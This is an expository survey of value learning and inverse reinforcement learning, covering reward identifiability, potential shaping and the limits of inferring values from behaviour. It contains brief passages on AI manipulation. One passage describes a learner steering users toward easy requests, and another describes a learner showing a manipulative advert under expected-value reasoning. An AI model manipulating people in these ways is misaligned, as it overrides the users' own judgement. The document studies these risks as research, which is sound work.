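Many researchers still use utility functions as approximations. A utility function is compact and can predict choices in new situations, whereas a list of a person's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance about cases not on it. A utility function can also combine several values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a separate measure for each value and then the weight each agent gives to it. The method can therefore represent two agents who agree on what counts as safe but disagree about how much safety matters.

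The main objection is that a weighted sum still ranks every pair of options, including pairs that a person's own preferences leave unranked. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method in simulations of firefighting and route choice, which cannot show whether real people have such weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nevertheless accept the approximation for narrow decisions such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort.

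For broader uses, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace preferences as the target. A preference records that one option ranks above another but not why, so a learner cannot tell how the preference should extend to new cases. They suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate concepts, such as honesty and helpfulness, weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. In their view, an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role and that the people affected have agreed on. A general assistant, for example, would follow the ideal of a good assistant instead of maximising its user's preferences. This would give it some basis for responding to Alice, whose preferences conflict.

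But norms conflict too. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that an instruction to be "helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it, so a system has to decide which principle takes priority in each case. A learner also still has to infer what honesty or helpfulness means to people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think decisions alone may not contain enough information for this, and propose using what language models have learned from human text.

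Spizzirri also criticises learners that, as Russell recommends, remain uncertain about a person's utility function. Such a learner assigns probabilities only to candidate utility functions, so it gives no probability to the possibility that the person has none. In the emigration example, it might assign equal probability to a preference for freedom and a preference for security. It would then treat the person's preference as a fact it has not yet discovered, and might keep asking. If Ariely and colleagues are right about how people form valuations, its questions may create the answer it eventually gets.

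A natural reply is to add candidates that allow for gaps in a person's ranking, such as utility functions that give each option a range of values or several separate scores. Uncertainty over this larger set covers the possibility that two options are incomparable. Spizzirri calls this a real improvement but objects that the system must eventually act, and must then apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. An arbitrary choice seems less damaging than Spizzirri suggests, because a person who finds two options incomparable can't complain that the system chose the worse one. The argument also relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure, which is influential but not proven. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool under outside monitoring.

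### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much these problems matter depends on what the learner is meant to do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two aims in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious learner tries to infer what a person wants in the very long term, completely enough that it could keep pursuing the person's goals after their death. A narrow learner infers what the person is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones.

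The ambitious aim requires answers to questions people are uncertain or inconsistent about, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. It also requires answers about situations nobody has faced, including those that involve new technologies or decisions about what kinds of creatures to care about. Christiano doubts that a unified notion of "what I want" exists in many of these cases.

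Narrow learning requires a person to have consistent preferences only over the options in one task. Someone who cannot compare freedom with security can still say which appointment suits them. Their preferences have little time to change during a short task, and the learner can ask again if their circumstances change later. The learner also does not have to settle every inconsistency. Christiano would be content if it did at least as well as a person and made only improvements that people would reliably recognise as such.

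The obvious objection is that sufficiently capable machines could plan for the long term much better than people, and a learner restricted to simple improvements would waste this ability. Christiano replies that people have some clear goals that support many others, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and understanding what they want. A narrow learner could use its full ability to pursue these goals while leaving people's final aims open. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors or carry out sophisticated plans one step at a time.

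This defence requires the learner to have a sound concept of control, which is harder to infer than a preference for a particular time on Tuesday. Reward functions learned in narrow contexts are also difficult to combine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a reward function learned in one context is unlikely to work in another. If an assistant has a separate reward function for each kind of request and maximises the total, it has an incentive to steer its user towards the requests that are easiest to satisfy.

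## What behaviour reveals when the decision rule is known

Suppose a learner has unlimited data on a person's behaviour and a correct behavioural model, and knows the transition function and the discount rate. No real learner is in this position, but the case isolates any uncertainty about the person's values that comes from the kind of data the learner has. More data of the same kind or a better behavioural model would not remove this uncertainty.

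### When ambiguity is harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function f of the person's true reward function R. With unlimited data, the learner can determine f(R), which is the person's policy if the learner watches behaviour and the probability of each possible answer if it asks questions. Two reward functions with the same f(R) produce the same data, so the most a learner can find out from that source is which group of reward functions R belongs to, where all members of a group give the same value of f.

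Whether that is good enough depends on the use. Let g(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For example, an optimal shopper behaves the same way whether a trip to the shop is worth 3 or 30, so the two reward functions fall into one group. A learner can use either function to plan this person's walks, but the choice between them matters when it estimates how much a grocery delivery is worth to the person.

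The same test can compare sources of data. One source is at least as informative as another if it can separate every pair of reward functions that the other can. When a method first reduces behaviour to a summary, everything it computes from that summary is at least as ambiguous as the summary itself, because further processing cannot restore lost information.

### Potential shaping

The most important ambiguity is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward for every step:

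R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step, a the action and s′ the state after it. Over a whole sequence of steps, the potential that one step adds is subtracted again by the next, and only the first term survives:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

This kind of shaping therefore changes the return of every plan from a given starting state by the same amount. Since the person cannot choose where they start, it does not affect which plan is best or how much better that plan is than the others. Other shaping rewards, such as the points for targets in the boat race, can change the best policy.

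For example, a person might receive a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the shop and 0 for every other step. The discount rate is 0.9, and the potential is 0 at home and −10 in the shop.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk from home to the shop | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −8 |
| Stay at the shop | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 2 |
| Walk from the shop to home | 0 | 0 + 0 + 10 = 10 |
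| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Under the true rewards, going to the shop and staying there has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Under the shaped rewards, the return is −8 + 18, which is also 10. Under both, staying at home gives 0 and walking back and forth gives about 5.3, so both reward functions favour going to the shop and staying there. But someone who read the shaped rewards as likes and dislikes would conclude that this person hates going to the shop and loves leaving it.

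If the discount rate falls to 0.5, going to the shop and staying there has a return of 2 under the true rewards, so it still beats staying at home. Under the shaped rewards its return is −8 + 2 = −6, so staying at home is the best policy. The potential no longer cancels because the shaping used a factor of 0.9 and the return now uses 0.5. Each step that ends in the shop therefore adds an extra (0.9 − 0.5) × (−10) = −4, which outweighs the true reward of 1.

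The rewards of the grocery shopper and the walker, whom no amount of observation could tell apart, are related in the same way. With that example's discount rate of 0.5, a potential of 0 at home and −2 in the shop turns the shopper's rewards into the walker's.

Cao and colleagues measured this ambiguity for people who follow the causal-entropy model. They proved that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of value for each state, exactly one reward function for states and actions produces both the policy and those values. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. This leaves n numbers free, one for each state's value. In the home-and-shop example, there are four rewards and behaviour supplies two numbers.

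### Redistribution across outcomes

A second ambiguity arises when an action can have more than one outcome. Suppose a bus from home reaches the shop half the time and otherwise brings the person back. One reward function gives 2 for reaching the shop and 0 for returning home. Another gives −100 for reaching the shop and 102 for returning home. The average reward for boarding is 1 under both, and the person decides whether to board before knowing the outcome, so both lead to the same choices. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state, for any change in the rewards of individual outcomes that preserves the average for each action in each state.

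If the bus company improves the service and the bus arrives nine times in ten, the first function gives an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. The second gives 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 102 = −79.8. A learner that had inferred the second function would now keep the person off the bus, even though the bus suits them better than before.

One could avoid redistribution by attaching rewards only to states and actions, as Cao and colleagues do. "Take the bus" then has a single reward of 1, with nothing to redistribute. This simplification loses nothing in a fixed environment. But if the person cares about arriving, the 1 is an average based on the original odds of arriving, and it becomes wrong when those odds change.

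### What each kind of data determines

Skalse and colleagues worked out what each common type of data leaves undetermined. In the table, a history is a sequence of states and actions. A history is complete if it begins in a starting state and never ends.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
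| Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of histories of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete histories | At least everything that noisy ones leave open, and the scale |
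| Noiseless comparisons of histories of any length | At least the scale and rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments much more |

Optimal behaviour reveals the least about the person's values. The groups of reward functions it cannot distinguish are large, but every member of a group has the same best policies. The learner can therefore still plan perfectly in the environment where it learned, though it generally cannot rank the other policies. Suppose a trip from home to the shop is worth either 3 or 1.8, with the other rewards in the original home-and-shop table unchanged. "Always walk" is optimal in both cases, so an optimal person behaves the same way. If the path back from the shop then closes, the person should go to the shop and stay there if the trip is worth 3, for a return of 3 against 2 at home, but should stay at home if it is worth 1.8.

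The result for optimal behaviour also assumes that the person sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best. Skalse and Abate prove that without this condition the data may not even determine the best policies. Someone who always takes the same one of two trains might find them equally good or might think the other one worse, and a learner that wrongly treats them as equal could put the person on the worse train.

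Boltzmann-rational behaviour is more informative than optimal behaviour, although it contains mistakes. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy behaviour each determine the ranking of all policies in the environment where the learner observed the behaviour. The learner can infer how much a person loses by a mistake from how often they make it. For example, a person who walks to the shop in 73 per cent of the hours they begin at home loses less by staying than one who walks in 95 per cent.

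Comparisons work the same way. In the usual noisy model, the probability p that the person prefers the first history to the second satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (return of the first − return of the second)

A learner that knows β can calculate the difference in value between two options once it has seen a person choose between them often enough. If the person never makes mistakes, the learner can tell only which option they value more. Suppose a thriller is worth 3 to someone and ironing 0, while a documentary is worth either 2 or 1. If they never make mistakes, they rank the thriller first, the documentary second and ironing last in both cases. If they have β = 1, they choose the thriller over the documentary 73 per cent of the time when the documentary is worth 2, and 88 per cent when it is worth 1.

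The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. If the thriller has an even chance of being sold out, leaving the person with the ironing, going to the cinema is worth 1.5 on average. The person should stay in with the documentary if it is worth 2, and go to the cinema if it is worth 1. Noiseless comparisons may therefore not be enough even to find the best policy. A person who never makes mistakes could still reveal such differences by comparing lotteries, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction of utility. Only the scale, the rewards for unreachable steps and the harmless kind of shaping would then remain undetermined.

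The advantage of noisy answers depends on the noise having this exact form. If the person chose the worse option in 5 per cent of comparisons regardless of what was at stake, we could infer from the frequencies which option is better, but not how much better. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. It also affects learners trained on people's comparisons of chatbot answers.

The table also shows that the choice of questions matters. If every history starts at home, the grocery shopper and the walker give each complete history the same return, because the potential at home is 0. A learner therefore can't distinguish them by comparing complete histories. But it could ask whether one walk home from the shop is better than one quiet hour at home. The shopper values the walk at 0 and the walker values it at 2, while both value the quiet hour at 1. The learner can't get this comparison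 from the person's behaviour, because the person never has both actions available at once.

### Why inferred values may not transfer

So far the learner has used the reward function in the same environment where it was learned. But most uses of learned values, such as predicting the effects of a new tax, involve a different environment.

Skalse and colleagues prove a negative result for any behavioural model that cannot detect redistribution. It concerns the actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one. Whatever average rewards are assigned to these actions in the new environment, some reward function has exactly those averages and fits the old data perfectly.

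Skalse and Abate extend this with a measure of the distance between reward functions, which runs from 0, for functions that rank all policies identically, to 1. In the original environment, the functions that fit Boltzmann-rational behaviour are all at distance 0 from each other. After any change in the transition function, however small, the distance between these functions can be as large as 1. The same is true after any change in the discount rate, as long as the person's actions have some effect on what happens next. Both results apply to optimal, Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy behaviour.

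These theorems concern the worst function in the set, which a learner need not choose. Small changes are harmful only when the function contains extreme numbers. In the shop example, changing the discount rate from 0.9 to 0.89 would reverse the preference for the shop only if the shop's potential were below −100. If the bus arrived 51 per cent of the time instead of 50, the function with −100 and 102 would give an average of −1.02, while the average for a pair of numbers closer to zero would hardly change. A prior that makes very large rewards improbable therefore offers some protection that the behaviour itself does not.

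### Several environments or discount rates

The most direct remedy is to watch the person in more than one environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose the environments. They first separate two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, which they consider superficial, arises because the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as with any utility function. Better experiments can remove the second kind, experimental ambiguity.

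In one example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, though less, and pass through it when doing so takes no extra time. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. If the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, then it values y, and the distances indicate how much.

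If the learner can create any transition function it likes, a few experiments are enough. The procedure assumes an optimal person and rewards that depend only on the state. It has two stages:

1. The learner pairs up the states and lets the person either stay in one or move to the other. Each choice shows which state of the pair is better. Every round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst.
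2. In each remaining state, the person can either stay or accept a gamble between the best and worst states. The learner adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent, which places the state on a scale from 0 to 1.

The second stage repeats the calculation that placed the documentary between the thriller and ironing. Because the learner can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. About 20 experiments would be enough for 100 states and a precision of one hundredth.

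Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic, so they also study a learner that must choose from a fixed set of environments. It picks the one guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate reward functions. In a simulation on a 10-by-10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest 0. The learner could change the grid only by adding walls. Even the best result from a single maze misjudged some square by more than 5, but choosing successive mazes in this way proved effective at identifying the rewards. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) pursued the same idea across several tasks, with the explicit aim of generalising to new ones.

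For people who follow the causal-entropy model, Cao and colleagues showed that two environments are typically enough. The difficulty is that a choice depends on both its immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to. A different discount rate or transition function changes only the second. Suppose β is 1 and the learner also observes someone who has the grocery shopper's rewards but is more patient, with a discount rate of 0.9. This person walks in about 61 per cent of the hours that begin at home and 83 per cent of those that begin at the shop. A walker with the same patience would walk in 73 per cent of both.

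The condition for this to work is that the two environments are "value-distinguishing". Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discount rates and T₁ and T₂ the transition functions. Two functions v₁ and v₂ that assign values to states would hide a difference in rewards if, for every state s and action a,

v₁(s) − γ₁ · (average of v₁ after a under T₁) = v₂(s) − γ₂ · (average of v₂ after a under T₂)

Constant functions always satisfy this equation. If it holds only when at least one of the two functions is constant, the learner can recover the reward function up to an added constant. The size of the person's mistakes now determines the reward function's scale.

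This condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount rates. When only the discount rate differs, the test simplifies to requiring that the differences between the actions' transition matrices together have a rank one below the number of states. The home-and-shop example has two states, so the required rank is 1, and it passes because staying and walking lead to different places.

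Passing the test may not be enough in practice. Cao and colleagues note that two environments can satisfy the condition so narrowly that small errors in the estimated policy produce large errors in the rewards. This goes against the purpose of Hadamard's third condition, that solutions should change continuously with the data, even if it does not strictly violate it. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank test can be misleading when the learner has only estimates of the transition probabilities.

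They also found a limit that remains however many environments the learner observes. Suppose part of the state changes by itself, like the weather, and the person's actions have no influence on it. Adding 5 to every reward on sunny days then raises the return of all plans equally, so it never affects a choice. A learner that observed people for ever, in every climate, could find out whether they prefer to walk or take the bus in the rain, but not how much they mind the rain itself. This is harmless as long as nobody can change the weather, but it matters for a machine that gains influence over something the people it learned from could never affect.

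However, the learner does not always need to identify the reward function fully. If the weather remains outside everyone's control in the new environment, for example, the learner does not need the missing information. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward function that fits two observed environments also yields an optimal policy in a third. Rawat and Rust also distinguish transfer from identification in their survey.

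The latest work aims to get such transfer from few demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have the learner first cycle through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each new demonstration in the environment that would add the most information about rewards that matter for transfer and are still uncertain. They prove that the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

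Their guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and for environments outside the available set it holds only up to an error that more data cannot remove. The approach suits a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's friction is easier than getting more of a skilled operator's time. In ordinary life, people's behaviour is easy to observe, but nobody can rearrange a town to see what its residents value. A learner can wait for natural changes, such as a new bus route, but has to assume that the person's values stayed the same while their circumstances changed.

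### Deadlines and cycles

In some environments, a single set of observations is enough to identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies people who follow the causal-entropy model for a fixed number of steps, in an environment where the outcome of each action is certain. It distinguishes weak identification, where the learner can find the relative value of whole histories with the same starting point, from strong identification, where the learner can find the reward for each action in each state, up to a constant.

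When outcomes are certain and there is a single starting state, the weak form always holds. If the person can also get from any state and action to any other, the strong form is possible exactly when no number greater than one divides the length of every cycle. This condition fails, for example, if a person must walk every hour and can return home only after an even number of hours. Being able to stay put for one step satisfies it, because staying put is a cycle of length one. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to design a maze in which the mouse can stay where it is.

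The grocery shopper and the walker could not be told apart in the home-and-shop example, even though it allows staying, because it has no deadline. In the last hour before a deadline there is no future to consider, so with β = 1 the choice depends only on immediate rewards. The shopper then walks with probability 88 per cent if at home, and is as likely to stay as to walk if at the shop. The walker walks with probability 73 per cent from either place. Choices in the last hour therefore show how the actions compare within each place. Choices in the hour before it show how the places compare, because the person then also considers where they will spend the last hour.

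This requires a deadline that the person knows about and plans for, and rewards that stay the same as it approaches. A timed trial in a maze may meet these conditions, but most of a person's life does not. The learner also needs to observe the same period many times, as Cao and colleagues note, whereas one long record can be enough when there is no deadline.

Rewards are harder to identify when actions have random outcomes. In a counterexample by Kim and colleagues, the next state is completely random whatever the person does, and rewards depend only on the state. The person cannot influence their rewards, so every such reward function produces the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that rewards can still be identified when outcomes are random if the actions are varied enough. For example, it is enough that the environment does not cycle with a fixed period, every state can be reached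 from every other, and each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

### Rewards known in advance

Econometricians usually deal with the ambiguity by assuming that they already know some of the rewards. Kang gives a proof of a 2002 theorem by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, which states that if the learner knows the reward for one action in every state, behaviour determines the rewards for all the other actions. In a classic study of bus maintenance, for instance, the economist takes the cost of replacing the engine as given.

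The proof has three steps. Let a₀ be the action with a known reward:

1. The logarithm of the probability of an action, minus that of a₀, equals the difference between their Q-values. Behaviour therefore shows how much better or worse each action is than a₀.
2. The value V(s) of each state must satisfy V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ · (average of V after a₀) − log(probability of a₀ in s). Everything here except V is known, and the equation has exactly one solution.
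3. With V and all the Q-values known, the reward for any action is its Q-value minus γ times the average value of the next state.

Potential shaping changes the reward for staying in a state by −(1 − γ)Φ(s). Knowing the reward for staying both at home and at the shop therefore rules out every potential except zero. Rawat and Rust mention an alternative condition, in which some policy is known to have an average reward of zero in every state.

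Kang describes the assumption as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is right for fitting behaviour, since any value for the known action fits equally well. But recovering the person's actual values requires the correct number, and an error in it can lead to larger errors in the inferred rewards. In the first shaping example, suppose the learner correctly takes staying at home to be worth 0 but takes staying at the shop to be worth 2 instead of 1. It will infer exactly the shaped rewards, with −8 for going to the shop and 10 for leaving. The error of 1 becomes a potential of −10 because the shaping formula divides it by 1 − γ. Economists can look up the price of an engine, but it is less clear where a learner would find the value of an hour at home.

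Another approach is to restrict the form of the reward function. Cao and colleagues show that if rewards depend only on the state, and actions link the states closely enough, behaviour often determines the rewards up to a constant. This restriction is partly testable, because most policies fit no state-only reward function. Adversarial IRL uses the restriction when it trains a network to distinguish the person's behaviour from a machine's imitation and tries to split the network's score into a reward and a potential. Kang finds that a successful split requires that rewards depend only on the state, outcomes are certain, states are suitably linked and training is completed perfectly. The first condition fails if a person enjoys walking for its own sake, because the pleasure comes from the action rather than the place.

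### Combining kinds of feedback

People also reveal their values by answering questions, pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose interpreting all of these as choices, often implicit, that people make based on their reward function. Someone who switches off a vacuum cleaner has chosen the result of stopping it over the result of letting it continue. Once the learner has specified the options in each case, it can use the same calculation for every type of feedback and combine the results.

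Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data together leave less ambiguity than either does alone if each resolves something the other does not. For example, Q-values rule out potential shaping but not redistribution, while the exact returns of complete histories rule out redistribution but not every kind of shaping. Skalse and colleagues add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so data from a second environment may help more than a second type of feedback from the first. Comparisons of short histories are an exception, as the question about the walk home showed.

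Both the content and the timing of a correction provide information. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot's movements. The content indicates that the person prefers the new movement to the one the robot had planned, though not that it is the best possible. The timing indicates something about the movement up to that point. Wang tried two interpretations: that the person saw the movement getting steadily worse, or that they saw it improve for a while and then get worse.

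The content of the corrections was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, and their timing was particularly useful for predicting corrections. A learner that used both did well on both tasks, including with people it had not been trained on. These tasks serve as substitutes for comparing the learned values with the person's true values, which nobody can observe directly. Success at them does not establish that the learned values are unique. Interpreting the timing also requires an assumption about how people decide to intervene. A person who was distracted, or who politely waited to see whether the robot would recover, would step in later than either interpretation predicts.

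## When the decision rule or the person's beliefs are unknown

The results on potential shaping and redistribution assume that the learner knows how a person's values turn into choices. Nobody has a complete account of this for real people. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano considers a learner that lacks such an account but has unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" problem because real learners have much less to work with, but he thinks researchers have made very little progress on it.

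Asking the person does not help, because the table already contains the answer they would give to any question. The learner still has to decide which answers are sincere and well informed.

### Three explanations of one slice of cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why such a table is not enough. They treat a decision rule, which they call a planner, as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. The learner knows the person's policy perfectly and has to split it into a decision rule and a reward function such that

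p(R) = π

Suppose a person is alone with a slice of cake and eats it. At least three splits fit:

| Split | Decision rule | Reward for eating | Reward for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Eat the cake, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |

A learner deciding whether to buy more cake would buy it under the greedy split and keep it away from the person under the anti-greedy one. Under the indifferent split, it would have no reason to do either. The same behavior also fits the more familiar explanation that the person enjoys cake but cares more about their health, and gives in to temptation.

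Armstrong and Mindermann call the three splits in the table degenerate. A learner can construct them mechanically from any policy, however complicated. For the indifferent split, it uses the policy itself as the decision rule and sets all rewards to zero. For the greedy split, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else, so the person never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy split reverses both the rewards and the decision rule, so the person always makes the worst possible choice.

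Their first theorem is more general. For any policy and any reward function, some decision rule turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the rule that ignores the rewards and always returns the policy. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. A learner that knows the person is Boltzmann-rational can rank all policies in the environment where it observed the person, but a learner that doesn't know the decision rule cannot. Observing the person in more environments does not solve the problem either. Someone who eats cake at home, in cafés and at weddings may love cake, or may hate it and follow a perverse decision rule.

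Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of a problem that the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless one adds a further assumption. In this case, the "is" is the person's behaviour and the "ought" is their reward function. The gap also appears in Bayes' rule, where the learner needs the probability of the behaviour under each candidate reward function:

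probability of π given R = Σ (probability of π given R and p) × (prior probability of p)

The sum runs over all decision rules p, so without a prior over them, the left-hand side is undefined and the learner cannot update.

Predictive accuracy, the usual standard for choosing between models, cannot replace this prior, because all the splits predict the person's behaviour perfectly. To do better than imitate the person, a machine has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair", and doubts that it is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He thinks a simple model of mistakes is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

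### The half-maximal regret bound

If every reward function remains possible, a learner might still try to limit the damage by acting cautiously. A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) restricts how well this can work. The paper studies machines that observe their rewards through a faulty channel. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a household robot's reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. If any fault is possible, that reading may be false, but so may the readings the robot gets when it bakes a cake. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating behaviour as a faulty signal of values.

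The proof assumes rewards lie between 0 and 1 and pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, 1 − R, which is high wherever R is low. Both fit the learner's data, because some fault or decision rule produces the same observations from either.

For any policy the learner might follow, let x be its expected total reward under R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest values of x across all policies.

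1. If R is the true reward function, the learner's regret is M − x.
2. If the mirror image is true, the learner gets t − x, while the best policy gets t − m. The regret is x − m.
3. These two regrets add up to M − m whatever x is, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

M − m is the regret of the worst policy under R. Choosing the R for which this difference is largest gives

worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × the largest regret any policy can have

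Suppose the learner decides on each of ten evenings whether to serve cake. If the person likes cake, each evening with it is worth 1 and each evening without it is worth 0. If they hate it, these values are reversed. Serving cake every evening risks a regret of 10, and so does never serving it. The learner minimizes its worst-case regret by serving cake on five evenings, which gives a regret of 5 either way.

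The bound describes the worst case and ignores how probable that case is. If someone eats cake every evening and a learner assigns only a 1 per cent chance to their hating it, the learner will serve cake every time, with an expected regret of 0.1. But to assign that chance, the learner needs a prior over decision rules, which it cannot get from observation. In the published reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission to the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer saw little new in this part. The unknown decision rule plays the same role as Everitt and colleagues' unknown fault, so the theorem carries over almost unchanged.

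Even with a sensible prior, a learner that can influence a person can end up manipulating them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a manipulative advert that makes people buy a product. The purchases could mean that the buyers now value the product and are acting rationally, or that their values are unchanged and the advert has overridden their judgement. Suppose that leaving a person alone is worth 1, and that showing the advert is worth 30 if they really come to value the product and 0 if they do not. A learner that assigns only a 5 per cent probability to a real change of values will still show the advert, because its expected value is 1.5.

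### Why preferring simple explanations may not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Many impossibility results of this kind disappear once the learner has such a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that preferring simplicity is not enough to identify a person's values when their decision rule is unknown.

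They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them. A learner that follows Occam's razor in this sense halves a candidate's prior probability for every extra bit in the candidate's shortest program.

The argument that the degenerate splits are simple has three steps:

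1. A program for any split that fits can produce the policy with one extra instruction, to apply the decision rule to the reward function. So no split can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. A program for the policy can produce each degenerate split with a few extra instructions. The greedy split, for example, needs only "reward whatever this program does" and "take the action with the highest reward".
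3. The degenerate splits are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest split of all.

For instance, suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has a million bits and each conversion adds at most 20. Every split then has at least 999,980 bits, and the degenerate ones have at most 1,000,020.

A similar argument applies to the split that people would consider sensible. Define −p as the decision rule that treats any reward function the way p treats its negative. The two minus signs then cancel:

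(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Whatever the sensible split between a person's values and their decision rule, reversing both produces the same behaviour. The person then wants the opposite of everything they seem to want and consistently acts against those wants. This reversed split takes at most a few more bits to describe than the original. Its description can't be much shorter either, because reversing it again restores the original.

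Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the sensible split and every other split needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by defining a reasonable language as one in which none of the conversions adds more than some small number of bits. The conversions involve little more than attaching a zero, searching for a maximum or changing a sign, which any ordinary language can do briefly. Which languages count as reasonable in general is a long-standing open question, so the results are proven only for languages that meet this condition.

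Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Counting running time as well as length may not rule out the greedy split. Comparing the rewards for all the actions seems to require running the policy once for each, but a slightly longer program can recognise this situation and run the policy only once. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the indifferent split, whose rewards are all zero, while limiting only that of the decision rule favours the greedy one. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate splits, but would still allow a mixture that uses the indifferent split in some situations and the greedy one in others.

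### Whether the sensible split is complex

None of this would matter much if the sensible split were the shortest. Being even 40 bits shorter than its nearest rival would make it about a trillion times as probable. But Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible split is considerably longer than the shortest one. They cannot prove this because by "sensible" they mean consistent with human judgements about rationality, and formally defining those judgements would probably solve the problem.

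They give three reasons for the conjecture. First, a sensible split has to include a lot of detail about mistakes, such as how strongly the arbitrary numbers in the experiment by Ariely and colleagues affected each person's price for each product. The degenerate splits contain no such detail, since in them the person is either never wrong or always as wrong as possible.

Second, people disagree about what counts as a mistake, so a split must specify whose judgement it follows. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people violate the independence axiom. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values,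 without success.

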